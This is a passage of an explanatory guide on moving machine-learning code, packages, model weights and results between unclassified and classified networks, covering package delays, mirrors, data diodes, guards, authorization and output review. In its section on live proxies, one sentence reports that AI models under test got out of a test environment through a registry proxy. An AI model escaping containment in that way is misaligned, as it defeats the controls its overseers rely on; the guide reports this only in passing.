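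The argument for a delay depends on how quickly people find malicious packages. *package managers need to cool down* cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which had a window of less than a week. The five attacks on the AWS list lasted between 30 minutes and a day. In 2025, PyPI handled 92% of malware reports within 24 hours and the slowest in four days, although some time may pass before anyone reports the malware.

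AWS recommends waiting one day before using a newly published package. A week seems better for a high side, where transfers are slow anyway and the extra wait matters little. Security fixes will also arrive late, so the organization needs a way to let urgent ones through. The delay also has to apply when the team chooses its versions and creates the lockfile. AWS explains that the delay setting has no effect on an installation from a lockfile, so a lockfile made this morning without the delay could include a package that an attacker published last night.

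A live proxy is the most convenient method and is appropriate on the low side. Iron Bank, the US defense department's container repository, uses one to supply its build pipelines, as its *Available Nexus Proxy Repositories* describes. A truly air-gapped network cannot have a live proxy, but some less strictly isolated environments do, and their safety depends heavily on it. OpenAI (2026) reported that in July 2026 a registry proxy, the only permitted network path out of one of its test environments, failed to contain the models under test.

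### How the Turing safe haven varies access by sensitivity

The Alan Turing Institute's platform shows how one organization chose among these methods. Arenas, Atkins and colleagues (2019), in *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud*, sorted research projects into five tiers, from public data at Tier 0 to data that states or organized criminals may try to steal at Tier 4. The rules on packages become stricter as sensitivity rises:

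- At Tiers 0 and 1, researchers install packages directly from the internet.
- Tier 2 is for confidential but less sensitive work, including records that the institute is confident nobody can trace to a person. Researchers can install anything from a full mirror. Arenas and colleagues suggested a short delay, but warned that a long one would hold back security fixes and frustrate researchers, who are often early adopters.
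- Tier 3 covers most personal data and sensitive commercial or government information. Researchers can install only approved packages. To choose them, Arenas and colleagues recommended properties that are easy to check, such as the number of users and how often the developers release updates.

Data Safe Haven's *Safe Haven Management design* explains how a mirror can work without giving researchers a path to the internet. The institute uses two servers. The outer server downloads packages and pushes them to the inner server, which serves them to researchers. The outer server accepts no incoming connections, and the inner server cannot open outgoing ones. This is safer than a proxy but slower. The first full copy of PyPI can take two weeks, and a newly approved package becomes available only after the next update. The design allows a proxy instead, and in the version that *Managing allowlists*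 describes, Tier 3 uses one with a list of permitted packages.

That choice is weak evidence about classified networks. Arenas and colleagues equate Tier 3 with the UK government's OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE category and assume that attackers at that tier do not include states. The UK's SECRET category corresponds to Tier 4.

Approving a package takes staff time at Tier 3. Under Data Safe Haven's *Software approval policy*, a researcher who wants a new package explains what it does, what the alternatives are and what risks it brings. A member of the project team then decides. The reviewer checks for packages with misleadingly similar names, and for people using PyPI to bring in unapproved data, since anyone can upload files there without review.

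The platform also reduces requests by installing common software in advance. According to Data Safe Haven's *Turing security configuration*, administrators can install the software while a new machine still has internet access, then lock the machine into the secure environment before any project data arrives. Arenas and colleagues particularly recommend this for PyTorch and TensorFlow, which are hard to set up by hand.

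On this platform, the researcher could install her parallel-reading library herself at Tier 2. At Tier 3 she would have to request it unless it was already on the list. Her own fifty lines of code would go through a separate import process at both tiers. She would place them in a folder she can write to but not read, and someone would review them before moving them inside.

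## Getting a package reviewed and moved into the high side

The researcher now has a signed bundle on the low side containing her fifty changed lines, the parallel-reading library, and the lists of hashes and components. Before she can run it on the protected data, she needs an approved route between the networks, approval for this bundle, and permission to run the new software on the high side. Different people usually grant these, and one approval doesn't guarantee the next.

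### From request to installation

Procedures vary between organizations. Logiq, a British consultancy, describes a general sequence in which staff validate a request, check the content and approve the transfer before anything crosses. For the data loader, with the high-side steps added, the sequence might look like this:

| Step | Who acts | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The researcher states what the bundle contains, where it should go and why the team needs it. | The form is incomplete, or the reason is unclear. |
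| Validation | A security officer confirms that she may make the request and that the route accepts this kind of file. | No approved route accepts the format. |
| Content check | A reviewer reads the fifty lines, and scanners examine the library. | A scanner raises an alarm, and the bundle sits in quarantine until someone investigates. |
| Approval | Software approves routine files automatically, and an official decides on unusual ones. | The official is busy or wants more evidence. |
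| Crossing | A data transfer agent carries a disc, or the team uploads the bundle to a diode or guard. | The agent is away, or the file exceeds a size limit. |
| Arrival check | A high-side administrator verifies the signature and hashes and scans the bundle again. | A file arrived damaged, and someone has to ask the low side for another copy. |
| Installation | The administrator installs the software if the system's authorization covers it. | The change needs a separate security decision. |

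Equipment speed matters mainly at the crossing. Most of the other steps can wait for a person.

### Removable media and the data transfer agent

The simplest route is by disc. A data transfer agent copies the bundle to a disc on the low side, scans it, carries the disc to a high-side computer and loads the bundle there.

DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form*, a template for US defense contractors, requires three signatures to authorize an agent. A manager makes the request. The candidate confirms they have been trained and accepts responsibility for following the procedure. A security manager or officer then certifies that the candidate knows the relevant classification guides. The form mostly addresses files leaving a classified system, where a mistake could disclose a secret, but it applies to data transfers in general.

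Under the Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), only designated people may make these transfers. The authorizing official, a senior person who accepts the security risk of running a system, decides whether to allow removable media. Anyone who stands in for that official must be at least a colonel or equivalent.

STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2025), a security checklist, calls for SIPRNet computers to be unable to write to removable media by default. It also calls for written procedures and a list of the people who may transfer data from the network. Blocking writes helps keep secrets from leaving on a disc, but it doesn't stop malware from arriving on one, so imports need their own checks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Data transfers* (2025) tells organizations to scan imported files for malicious content and for active content, meaning anything that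 can run, and to quarantine any file that fails until someone has reviewed it. For Secret and Top Secret systems, organizations should also verify the complete transfer logs at least monthly.

In *Strategies for Transporting Data Between Classified and Unclassified Networks*, a US Army engineering report, Arnold (2016) described the manual method as slow, insecure and prone to human error, but often standard. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) points out that a disc also bridges the air gap while it is in use. The connection is brief, which gives an attacker fewer opportunities, but the file may get little inspection beyond a virus scan unless the organization adds content filters and a detailed audit trail.

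Throughput depends on disc capacity and on how often an agent is free. A CD holds about 0.7 GB and an ordinary DVD holds 4.7 GB. The researcher's code would fit on either, but the 6.66 GB PyTorch development image would take two DVDs, and the 140 GB of weights for a 70-billion-parameter model would take 30. An external drive is more practical for files that large, but a finished disc has a security advantage because the high-side computer cannot write to it.

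### Data diodes

A data diode replaces the disc with a link that carries data in only one direction. An AWS (2024) white paper on cross-domain solutions describes a common design that uses a single strand of optical fiber. For imports, the low end has a transmitter and the high end has only a receiver, which can't send light, so no software fault can open a return path through the fiber.

This also breaks ordinary file transfer. Programs usually send files with TCP, a protocol in which the receiving computer acknowledges what has arrived and the sender repeats anything that is missing. No acknowledgment can return through a diode, so engineers put a proxy server at each end:

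1. The low-side proxy receives the file over a normal TCP connection and sends the acknowledgments itself.
2. It transmits the data through the fiber with UDP, a simpler protocol that doesn't need a reply.
3. The high-side proxy reassembles the file and opens a new TCP connection to the destination.

If the high-side proxy is switched off or loses part of the file, the low-side proxy cannot detect the problem. Arnold suggests sending each file several times or to several receivers, which makes a loss less likely but cannot guarantee delivery. High-side staff can find a damaged bundle by recomputing its hashes, but they need another route to ask for a new copy. Even confirming that the bundle arrived safely would send information out of the high side.

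The diode's main strength is that malware on the high side cannot use it to send secrets out. But OPSWAT, a company that sells transfer products, explains that a diode doesn't inspect content, so a malicious file crosses as easily as a legitimate one. An organization that relies on a diode therefore also needs filters, and checks on whatever leaves the high side by other routes.

Arnold found no bandwidth figures for the small Army diode he examined. Owl Cyber Defense (2023) advertises speeds of up to 10 gigabits per second for XD Bridge ST, which combines a diode with filters for structured and fixed-format data.

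### Guards that filter and rebuild files

A guard is a system between two networks that inspects each file and passes or blocks it. AWS describes a common form as a single hardened server with a separate network card for each security domain. Guards resemble firewalls, but a firewall mainly controls which computers and services may connect. A guard ends the connection on one side, examines the contents and starts a new connection on the other.

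Suppose the team sends up a spreadsheet of test settings with the data loader. A guard that used the methods in GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), part of New Zealand's government security manual, could process it as follows:

1. It determines the file type from the contents as well as the name, and blocks any type that is not on an approved list.
2. It opens archives and applies the same checks to the files inside. AFRL's *X-ARBITOR*, a guard from the US Air Force's research laboratory, also takes apart objects embedded within other objects.
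3. It scans everything for known malware, preferably with several scanning engines.
4. It converts the spreadsheet to a plain table of comma-separated values, which removes macros and other active content.
5. It compares each value with a schema, a formal description of what the table may contain. The number of files to read at once might have to be a whole number from 1 to 64.
6. It sends the new table to the high side. If a check fails, it quarantines the file for review by someone other than the sender.

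Rebuilding a file in this way can remove an attack that no scanner recognizes. If conversion would make the file useless, the guard can instead strip risky parts, such as scripts in a PDF. The New Zealand manual describes stripping as less secure than conversion.

A guard misses harmful content that satisfies its rules. For example, a wrong setting within the permitted range would pass every check above. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns that checks on more complex data are harder to trust. Partly for this reason, newer guidance relies less on any single device. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), presents cross-domain security as a way to manage risk along a whole data flow.

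Guards can also block legitimate transfers. Hagemann, Klotz and Gießel (2025), in *Enabling the Transfer of Large Files Across Security Domains in a Multinational Environment*, worked with a German military guard whose security hardware limited files to 400 MB. They split a 660 MB file into pieces to be reassembled on the other side, but the first attempt failed because the guard removed an unfamiliar header that gave each piece's position. After they switched off this cleaning, which is possible only in the laboratory, the transfer took between 3 minutes 38 seconds and 4 minutes 53 seconds, or about 2.3 to 3.0 MB per second. Sending two large files at once still failed.

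Gwin and Barrett (2016) reported in *Cross-domain Transfer* that one organization used three installations of another guard, the Air Force's ISSE, to move more than a billion files a year, or about 32 per second on average. They did not give file sizes, so the rate is little help in predicting how the guard would handle a container image.

The German tests and Owl's advertised maximum give a rough range of transmission times for machine-learning artifacts:

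| Artifact | DVDs needed | At the German guard's speed | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch development image, 6.66 GB | 2 | 37 to 49 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, 140 GB | 30 | 13 to 17 hours | 2 minutes |
| Text dataset, 4 TB | About 850 | 15 to 21 days | 53 minutes |

Both speeds are uncertain guides to how fast an import would run. Hagemann and colleagues sent their file from the high side to the low side, and a transfer in the other direction might be faster or slower. The Owl figure is a maximum for a product built around structured data, so it shows how much the link could carry rather than how fast a filter could inspect these files.

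### Why programs are harder to inspect than messages

Guards work best on messages with a fixed structure. In a position report, the latitude must lie between −90 and 90 degrees and the time must be valid. A filter can reject any report that breaks these rules, and those that pass can do little harm to the computer that reads them. A program is much less constrained. A valid Python file may load training data or delete it, so a reviewer has to work out what the code will do when it runs. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can answer such questions for every program.

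New Zealand's GCSB requires agencies to block all executables and active content from entering Confidential, Secret and Top Secret systems. It also recommends an exception process for blocked files that someone has a valid reason to transfer, and under these rules new software would have to come in through that process. Programs can also be hard to recognize. The researcher's fifty lines of code are plain text, and a filter that checks only the format could classify them as a harmless note.

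Rebuilding doesn't work well for software either. A PDF copy of a Word document still contains the text a reader needs, but a changed copy of a compiled library may not run. Any change also alters the library's hash, so the team's signature no longer matches. The guard therefore has to pass the file unchanged or reject it.

OPSWAT lists disk images, installers and container archives among the formats that traditional security tools struggle to inspect. Guards often limit how much memory and disk space they use to unpack an archive, because an attacker can make a small archive that expands until the machine fails. An ordinary container image with several gigabytes of layers might exceed the same limit. For model weights, a filter can check that a safetensors file has a valid header and the right length, but it cannot detect from the weights whether someone has trained the model to misbehave.

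Reviewers therefore depend heavily on evidence of where software came from and which tests it passed. Everfox's *Accelerating Software Adoption through Secure Pathways* (2025) advertises a system based on this idea, built with the software company Palantir. On the low side, the system scans a container bundle, records information about it and signs the record. After the transfer, software on the high side verifies the record and scans the bundle again before anyone can install it. The second scan is most useful if it uses a different scanner or newer malware definitions. The system is designed for containers, and other kinds of software would need custom work.

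### What Raise the Bar demands

In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the security requirements for cross-domain solutions, under the name Raise the Bar. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the requirements apply to all cross-domain solutions that protect US classified information and to those for export. Green Hills Software dates the first version to 2018 and notes that the White House told agencies in a January 2022 memorandum to report their progress toward meeting the requirements. NSA keeps the detailed standards on restricted government sites, so much of what outsiders know comes from officials' presentations and vendors.

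Vendors summarize the design principles as RAIN (redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable). Forcepoint's *Does Your Transfer Guard Raise The Bar?* advises customers to ask whether a guard has two independent filters for each type of data. If a bug in one filter lets a malformed image through, a second filter with different code may still catch it. "Always invoked" means that every file has to go through the filters, and "non-bypassable" means that no path leads around them.

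A device also has to pass government tests. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, Adam's presentation from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, describes several kinds. A full laboratory assessment covers every feature, including those the customer does not plan to use. A smaller assessment covers only what has changed since the last one. After installation, staff test the device again at its site and renew its accreditation every year. The requirements also change every year as NSA responds to new threats.

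These demands make new guards expensive. Adam estimates that building one takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, and recommends buying or modifying an existing product where possible. Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* predicted that cost, performance and operating procedures would change and that some vendors would leave the market. Owl competes in that market, but the prediction is plausible given the amount of testing required.

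The main inconvenience for a software team is that a guard's rules are hard to change. AWS warns that it can be cumbersome to add even a new message rule without affecting the system's security approval. If a team adopts a new packaging format, it may have to send its bundles by another route while the guard's owner seeks approval. X-ARBITOR reduces this problem for structured data by letting administrators add a format with a schema instead of new code, but there is no comparable schema for how a compiled program behaves.

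### Using an existing connection

Most teams should look for a cross-domain service that someone else already runs. Department of Defense policy requires teams to use an existing shared service when it meets their need. A new customer can join without further approval if neither the service's authorization nor its configuration has to change. The policy also allows an interim authorization within 24 to 48 hours for urgent, mission-critical needs, but routine engineering problems, such as a slow data loader, are unlikely to qualify.

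The U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy* (2025) centralizes access further. Units must request cloud-based transfer services, including those for software development, from a single office, the Enterprise Cloud Management Agency. They need a waiver from the Army's chief information officer to use anything else. The policy doesn't cover JWICS. Central control should make the services more consistent, but a development team may depend on an office with many other customers.

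DISA's link between its IL5 and IL6 software factories is a shared service for software teams that replaces hand-burned CDs. On June 24, 2025, Mohseni announced that the agency had approval to use an Amazon Web Services (AWS) cross-domain solution for the link, within a software factory called Citadel. The announcement does not name AWS Diode, but the link probably uses that service or something similar. Diode is relevant to the researcher's kind of work because it can carry compiled code as part of an automated development pipeline. Users put a file in cloud storage on one side, and software can start the transfer.

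The announcement calls the new process faster but gives no transfer times or number of users, and DISA does not appear to have published either since. An automated link is probably faster than a disc, but it may not shorten the whole import much if review and approval take up most of the time.

A shared service also doesn't supply the people to use it. In AFCEA's *Making DevSecOps More Available*, a report on a conference panel, DISA's John Machate said the agency had the tools for two levels of development environment but no one to run them, so individual programs had to pay for their own staff.

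### Permission to run the software

An approved transfer only puts the bundle on the high side. To run it, the team needs an authorization to operate (ATO), an official's decision to accept the security risk of running a system. An ATO usually covers a whole system, including its software, settings and safeguards, so the training system's ATO would normally cover the researcher's loader, which wouldn't need its own.

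Under Department of Defense policy, an authorizing official decides whether a system may operate, while a department-level committee decides whether a cross-domain solution may pass information between particular networks. Staff handle approval of each bundle separately, under the procedures for that connection. A library could pass every check at the boundary and still go unused on a high-side server because nobody has added it to the training system's approved software.

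It is often unclear whether a small code change needs a new decision. Machate complained that the Department of Defense has no standard for which source-code changes require a formal change request. He blamed much of the delay and paperwork on how agencies apply the Risk Management Framework (RMF), the government's process for assessing and authorizing systems. The researcher's fifty lines might go through as routine maintenance, but the new library is more likely to need a change request because it adds code from an outside supplier.

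### Continuous authorization and the Pentagon's reforms

A traditional ATO is based on an assessment at one point in time and often lasts up to three years. A significant change can reopen it, which fits poorly with a team that updates its program every week. Under continuous authorization, the official approves the way a team builds, tests and monitors its software. Each version that passes the agreed checks can then go into use without a new decision.

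A Pentagon memo of February 2022 set three conditions for continuous authorization. The team must monitor its security controls continuously, be able to defend the system against attacks as they happen, and build its software in an approved, secure pipeline. Meeting these conditions takes a lot of work in advance, and the authorizing official can withdraw authorization if the team stops meeting them.

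Some of the resistance is organizational. Matthew Palmer, a chief engineer at DISA, told the same AFCEA panel that Carnegie Mellon University had studied the agency's development practices and found no technical problems behind its difficulties. Managers felt they should personally filter every release. Palmer wanted them to control the approved process instead. DISA was also considering certification under RAISE 2.0, a Navy program that tailors security approval to this style of development. Palmer thought certification might spare the Navy some steps when it used software from DISA's factory.

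The Pentagon announced two broader reforms in 2025. The Software Fast Track initiative, which began that spring, is meant to speed up approval of commercial software through software bills of materials, independent assessments and automated review. In September the department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which is meant to replace slow, checklist-based use of the RMF. It has five phases, from design to operations, and its ten principles include continuous monitoring and authorization. This makes continuous authorization part of the department's general approach, whereas the 2022 memo reserved it for teams that met special conditions.

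Even with faster authorization, software would still have to be inspected at the boundary. Faster authorization could also be harder to achieve on the high side, because the authorizing official needs evidence from both networks. Test and scan results from the low-side pipeline have to be transferred with the software, and the high side needs its own monitoring tools that work without an internet connection.

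In the best case, the training system already has a continuous authorization that covers changes to its own code, and the researcher's fifty lines could run once they had crossed and passed the high-side checks. If the parallel-reading library needs separate approval, she could rewrite the loader to use Python's built-in parallel tools. That version might be slower, but she could send it up right away and start collecting results while the library waits for approval.

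## Bringing results and bug reports back to the low side

The version of the data loader that uses Python's built-in parallel tools has now run on the high side, where it crashed after reading about a third of the protected records. The researcher wants the error message and the loss curve up to the crash, but both need a review before they can move to the low side.

### Why downward review is stricter

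Nobody can recall a leaked secret, and cleanup can be expensive even if the secret only reaches a low-side computer that the organization owns. The *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting* (2025) from ISOO, the US office that oversees classification, records an industry representative saying that such a spill can cost millions of dollars when it involves solid-state drives, because contractors had no agreed way to wipe them. ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) add that the government owner of the data decides whether technical cleaning is enough or the contractor must destroy the drive.

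Reviewers also have to find hidden information. Electronic Design mentions software that looks for black text on a black background, pictures behind other pictures, and text inside images. Numbers can hide information too. Suppose a log holds 10,000 loss values with seven decimal places, and hostile code on the high side controls the last four. Those digits could carry about 17 kilobytes, or several pages of text, and a plot of the curve would look normal. Releasing only 100 values of three digits each would limit the hidden data to about 125 bytes.

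The problem of compilation applies to results as well as code. If a team reports that its loader reads 2,000 records per second and later reports that a full pass takes five hours, anyone with both reports can calculate that the dataset holds about 36 million records. Reviewers therefore need to know what the team has already released. A Department of Defense representative at the 2025 meeting warned that AI helps adversaries combine such data faster.

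### The US procedure for contractors

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees classified computer systems at US defense contractors. It calls a transfer from a higher classification to a lower one an assured file transfer. DCSA's *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2020) describes how to make one by hand. A trained data transfer agent does the copying. A subject matter expert, who knows the program and which facts about it are classified, makes sure that the files contain none of them. Those facts are set out in a classification guide. For a typical set of files, the work goes as follows:

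1. The agent creates an empty folder and copies in only the files for release, so that nothing else goes along by accident.
2. The agent converts each file to an approved format. Slides and drawings need a review in their original program first, because conversion merges their layers and nobody can then remove hidden text.
3. The reviewers read every file in full, including headers, comments and tracked changes. If a report contains an embedded spreadsheet, they save it separately and review it as its own file.
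4. They check that the file names are unclassified, and that the files together don't reveal more than each does alone.
5. The agent copies the files to a factory-fresh disc, write-protects it and compares the copies with the originals.
6. The agent labels the disc and records what it contains, who took part and when.

Two authorized people must be physically present throughout the transfer, so even a one-page result takes up two people's time. DCSA's *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)*, a page of questions and answers, explains that two separate approvals do not meet this rule and that the rule applies only to transfers from high to low.

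The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) set similar requirements for Secret and Top Secret systems. A trustworthy source, such as the chief information security officer or a delegate, must review, authorize and digitally sign each export. For manual exports, staff also validate the signature and search all text for keywords. A keyword search can catch a stray project name but would miss a revealing number. The September 2026 edition allows the security officer to authorize both people and systems as trustworthy sources, so software could apparently approve routine exports.

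### Formats and sampling

The 2020 manual approves five formats: plain text, HTML, JPEG, BMP and GIF. The authorization form on DCSA's website has the same list. Contractors can request others, but these need a rigorous review and the authorizing official's approval.

The list excludes much of what machine-learning tools produce. Matplotlib, a common Python plotting library, saves charts as PNG by default, and TensorBoard, a tool for following training runs, stores its logs as binary files. The team should instead export the loss curve as a plain text table. A table is easier to check than a picture, and the researcher can use it to draw her own chart. Under the manual's Unix instructions, reviewers must assume that compressed archives, binary databases and any unintelligible data are classified. Executable programs are not allowed to leave the high side, but staff can review the source code,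 send it down and compile it on the low side.

These rules may have changed. DCSA's *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)* says that contractors now follow a newer document, the DCSA Assessment and Authorization Guide, which the agency distributes through its authorization system or on request. The ISOO minutes from March 2026 describe the guide as newly published. A team should check the guide's list of formats before building reporting tools around the old list.

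The rules on sampling have also varied. *Trusted Download*, from DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service (DSS), let reviewers read as little as 20% of a large printed product but required them to read electronic files in full. The 2020 manual also tells reviewers to review all the files, not just random samples. Sampling is a poor way to find a single secret. If one page in a 1,000-page log is sensitive and a reviewer reads 200 pages at random, the reviewer has an 80% chance of missing it.

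For small results, paper may be simpler. The older rules said the only safe method was to print the results and have a person review them in full, because a printout cannot contain hidden file data. The 2020 manual still allows this and does not count it as an assured file transfer. A loss curve of 100 rounded values fits on one page, which someone could scan on the low side.

### What a machine-learning team wants back

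How hard a result is to release depends mostly on how much protected information it could contain and whether a person can read all of it. The table gives a rough ranking of the outputs of a training run.

| Result | What it might reveal | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Whether the program works on the real data | Easiest, since a reviewer can approve the format once |
| A few numbers, such as final loss and running time | The size or quality of the dataset, especially in combination | Usually easy if the team rounds them |
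| Loss curve | Unusual groups of records, or data hidden in the digits | Moderate, and easier with fewer points |
| Stack trace, the list of function calls in progress when a program failed | File names, record contents and the names of high-side modules | Hard in raw form, moderate after redaction |
| Sample outputs from the model | Text or images that closely resemble protected records | Hard, because someone who knows the data must examine each one |
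| Checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights during training | Potentially anything in the training data | Hardest, and usually best left on the high side |

The subject matter can change this order. If a test checks whether a model can recognize a particular submarine, a single "pass" may be classified. A stack trace from a crash in an ordinary library might contain nothing sensitive.

### How long civilian reviews take

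Secure research environments for medical and government records provide some of the best public evidence on how long such reviews take. Their output checkers look for results that could identify a person. OpenSAFELY, the English health-records platform, publishes its review rules and statistics.

The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) explains that researchers view their results inside the secure environment and check them for disclosure risks. They then fill in a form describing what each file shows and how they have protected it. Under OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests*, two trained checkers examine the files independently. Each checker approves a file, approves it subject to changes, or rejects it. Much of the training comes from a course that the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) commissioned in 2019. According to the Bennett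 Institute's *The OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023), it covers statistical risks and how to deal with someone unhappy about a rejection.

The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports on 447 output-checking requests between July 2021 and October 2022. A typical request contained five files. Checkers answered 49% of requests within two days and 91% within seven. These times run only to the first answer, so results that needed changes took longer to get out. In a sample of 75 requests, about 55% took less than 10 minutes to review and about 95% took less than 30, so most of the delay was probably time spent waiting for a checker. The article gives a turnaround of five days for the ONS's research service, and OpenSAFELY now aims to answer within five working days. The US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers also require a disclosure review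 before researchers can take results out.

OpenSAFELY's guidance breaks down the reasons for rejection, but doesn't give the share of requests that checkers reject:

| Problem | Approximate share of rejections |
|---|---|
| Counts that the researcher had not rounded | 30% |
| Too little explanation | 25% |
| Small counts, of seven or fewer, that the researcher had not removed | 20% |
| Missing underlying data | 10% |
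| Unsupported file type | 10% |

About 45% of rejections therefore came from missing explanations, missing data or the wrong kind of file, which a researcher could fix without changing the analysis. Software can catch some of the other problems before a checker sees them. DARE UK (2024), a program for research on sensitive data, describes SACRO, a tool that highlights problematic cells in a table and gives researchers immediate feedback. This leaves checkers more time for complicated results.

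### How far the comparison holds

Civilian and classified reviewers must both understand a result, consider what it reveals alongside earlier ones, and stop anything doubtful. Both also have trouble with repeated releases. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* warns that if researchers rerun an analysis after the records have changed slightly, the difference between the old and new results could expose a small group of patients, so checkers may have to block the new version. Two loss curves from almost identical datasets could similarly reveal something about the records that differ.

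The main difference is what reviewers protect. OpenSAFELY protects individual patients, so a checker can apply numerical rules such as removing counts of seven or fewer. An average over a million patients is usually safe. With classified data, the average itself may be secret, for example if it shows how accurately a sensor measures distance. Reviewers then need a classification guide and knowledge of the program, and rounding may not be enough. A state may also have planted code on the high side to smuggle information out.

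Unlike an uncleared low-side team, civilian researchers can also log in to the secure environment, read moderately sensitive results there and decide which ones to request. OpenSAFELY encourages them to wait for final results, and the median project had made only two requests. A machine-learning team would ask far more often. If ten researchers each wanted one release per working day, they would make about 210 requests a month, roughly five times OpenSAFELY's volume in late 2022. Frequent releases from a classified network would therefore probably take longer than OpenSAFELY's, unless the team automates most of the checks.

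### Why trained models usually stay on the high side

Training adjusts a model's weights to fit its data, so the weights contain information about the data. Besides general patterns, such as what a typical record looks like, this can include specific details, because large models memorize passages from their training data, especially repeated ones. Researchers have recovered names and phone numbers from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by generating large amounts of text with it and searching for memorized passages. A model trained on protected records should therefore have at least the same protection as the records, unless someone can show that it reveals less.

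It is hard to show by inspection that a trained model does not disclose protected information. ICODA (2021), an international alliance for COVID-19 data, told reviewers to release a result only if they understood it and were confident that it did not disclose protected information. Nobody can reach that level of confidence by reading billions of weights. A reviewer could try to make the model repeat its training data, but failure might only mean that the reviewer used the wrong prompts.

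Existing release rules would also stop most checkpoints. The DCSA manual's Unix instructions treat files that are neither text nor graphics as classified. OpenSAFELY normally releases only tables, figures and certain text files of up to 16 MB, far too small for a large model's weights. It does release the results of small statistical models. Researchers can request the output of a regression if they also state the population size and the degrees of freedom (roughly, how much data the model had in relation to its complexity). A regression has a limited number of coefficients, so a checker can read every one. But small models aren't always safe, because some, such as nearest-neighbor models, store the training records.

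One technical remedy is differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect the model, usually by adding random noise. It suits medical data, where the secret is usually about one person. It helps less if the secret is a pattern across thousands of records, because the model is supposed to learn such patterns.

The simplest solution is to leave the model's weights on the high side and release its evaluation scores. If the low-side team needs a model to experiment with, it can train one on public or synthetic data using the same code.

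### Debugging without seeing the data

A bug report usually needs to contain much less information than a checkpoint. The raw message from the data loader might list record 48,213 in a file called "coastal_2026_03.bin" as having a length of zero. The researcher needs to know only that the loader found an empty record, not the file name, which suggests where and when someone collected the data.

**Error codes.** Before the run, the team and a reviewer can agree on a short list of codes. E1 could mean an empty record, E2 a record over the length limit, E3 a file that would not open, E4 a lack of memory, and E9 any other failure. OpenSAFELY's job website similarly gives a fixed reason for a failed step, such as "dependency_failed" when an earlier step has failed. Codes are easy to release because a program can check that the report contains nothing else. However, they work only for failures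 that the team expected, and the researcher would learn almost nothing from an E9.

Agreeing on a report format early also saves time. Route Fifty's *DIA message system slashes clearance-level red tape* describes a Defense Intelligence Agency system in which one person prepared a document and another reviewed it in advance, so staff could send it to a less sensitive network as soon as someone needed it. Reviewers can't check the results of a training run in advance, but they can approve the format of the report and let software check the values.

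**Automatic redaction.** When code fails unexpectedly, a high-side program can turn the stack trace into a safer report. Building a new message from approved parts is better than deleting sensitive words from the old one, since nobody can list every sensitive word beforehand. The new message might contain the error type and the file names and line numbers from low-side code, which the researcher already has. The program would drop everything else, including the original error text and the names of high-side modules. The report for the empty record would then read "ValueError, loader.py, line 37".

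A line number can still reveal something about the data, for instance if that line runs only for one kind of record, so a person should read the redacted reports at first. OpenSAFELY is stricter and releases error logs only in exceptional circumstances. Researchers must copy the log and delete any data that isn't needed to understand the error.

To recreate the crash on the low side with stand-in data, the researcher needs a description of the record that caused it. High-side staff can find that record by splitting the data in half, keeping the half that still crashes the loader, and repeating. If a single record causes the fault, about 20 rounds can narrow a million records to one. Staff can then describe that record in general terms and submit the description for review. If the crash needs several records or happens only when two files open at the same moment, the search takes longer and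 may not work.

Some bugs require looking at the real data. An engineer with a clearance can open the failing record on the high side, step through the code and test a fix. The fix can then come down as source code, which is plain text and often only a few lines long. Reviewers still need to check it for facts about the data, such as the exact length of a record.

The engineer cannot avoid the review by phoning the researcher. OpenSAFELY forbids users from sharing unreleased results by describing them aloud, copying them onto paper or showing a screen, and a classified program needs the same restriction. If both people have access to the high side, they can discuss the full log there without releasing anything.

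For the crashed loader, code E1 and a line number would probably be enough. The researcher could add an empty record to her stand-in files, see the same error within minutes and correct the loader. If the code were E9 instead, she would next ask for the redacted stack trace, and she would need the engineer only if the trace didn't explain the crash.

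## Keeping the two sides on the same versions

The data loader crashed on an empty record, and the high-side staff need the training run finished this week. Before error code E1 has gone through review, a high-side engineer adds two lines that skip empty records and restarts the run. The loader now works, but the high side is running a program the low-side researcher has never seen. This is version drift, a growing difference between the software, data or models on the two sides. As drift grows, low-side tests become less reliable for predicting what will happen on the high side.

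### What can drift

Code is the most obvious thing to drift, but the loader could also fail because of differences in what surrounds it.

| What drifts | How it happens | How the data loader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | An engineer repairs the loader on the high side, and the low-side team never receives the repair. | The next low-side version overwrites the repair, and the loader crashes on empty records again. |
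| Dependencies | The low side upgrades a library before the high side does. | The new code uses an option that the older library doesn't recognize, so the program stops as it starts. |
| Platform services | The low-side cloud adds a storage feature that the high-side cloud lacks. | The loader asks for part of a file, and the high-side storage service rejects the request. |
| Data | A new sensor adds a field to the protected records, but the stand-in data keeps the old layout. | The loader reads the new field as if it were the next one and passes wrong values to the model. |
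| Models | The low-side team moves to a newer base model with a different vocabulary. | The loader turns words into the new model's code numbers, which stand for other words in the older high-side model. |

The data and model failures are worse than a crash because staff may not notice them. Training continues, and the only symptom may be a disappointing loss curve. A researcher could spend weeks adjusting the model when the problem is a version mismatch.

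### Urgent fixes and the second branch

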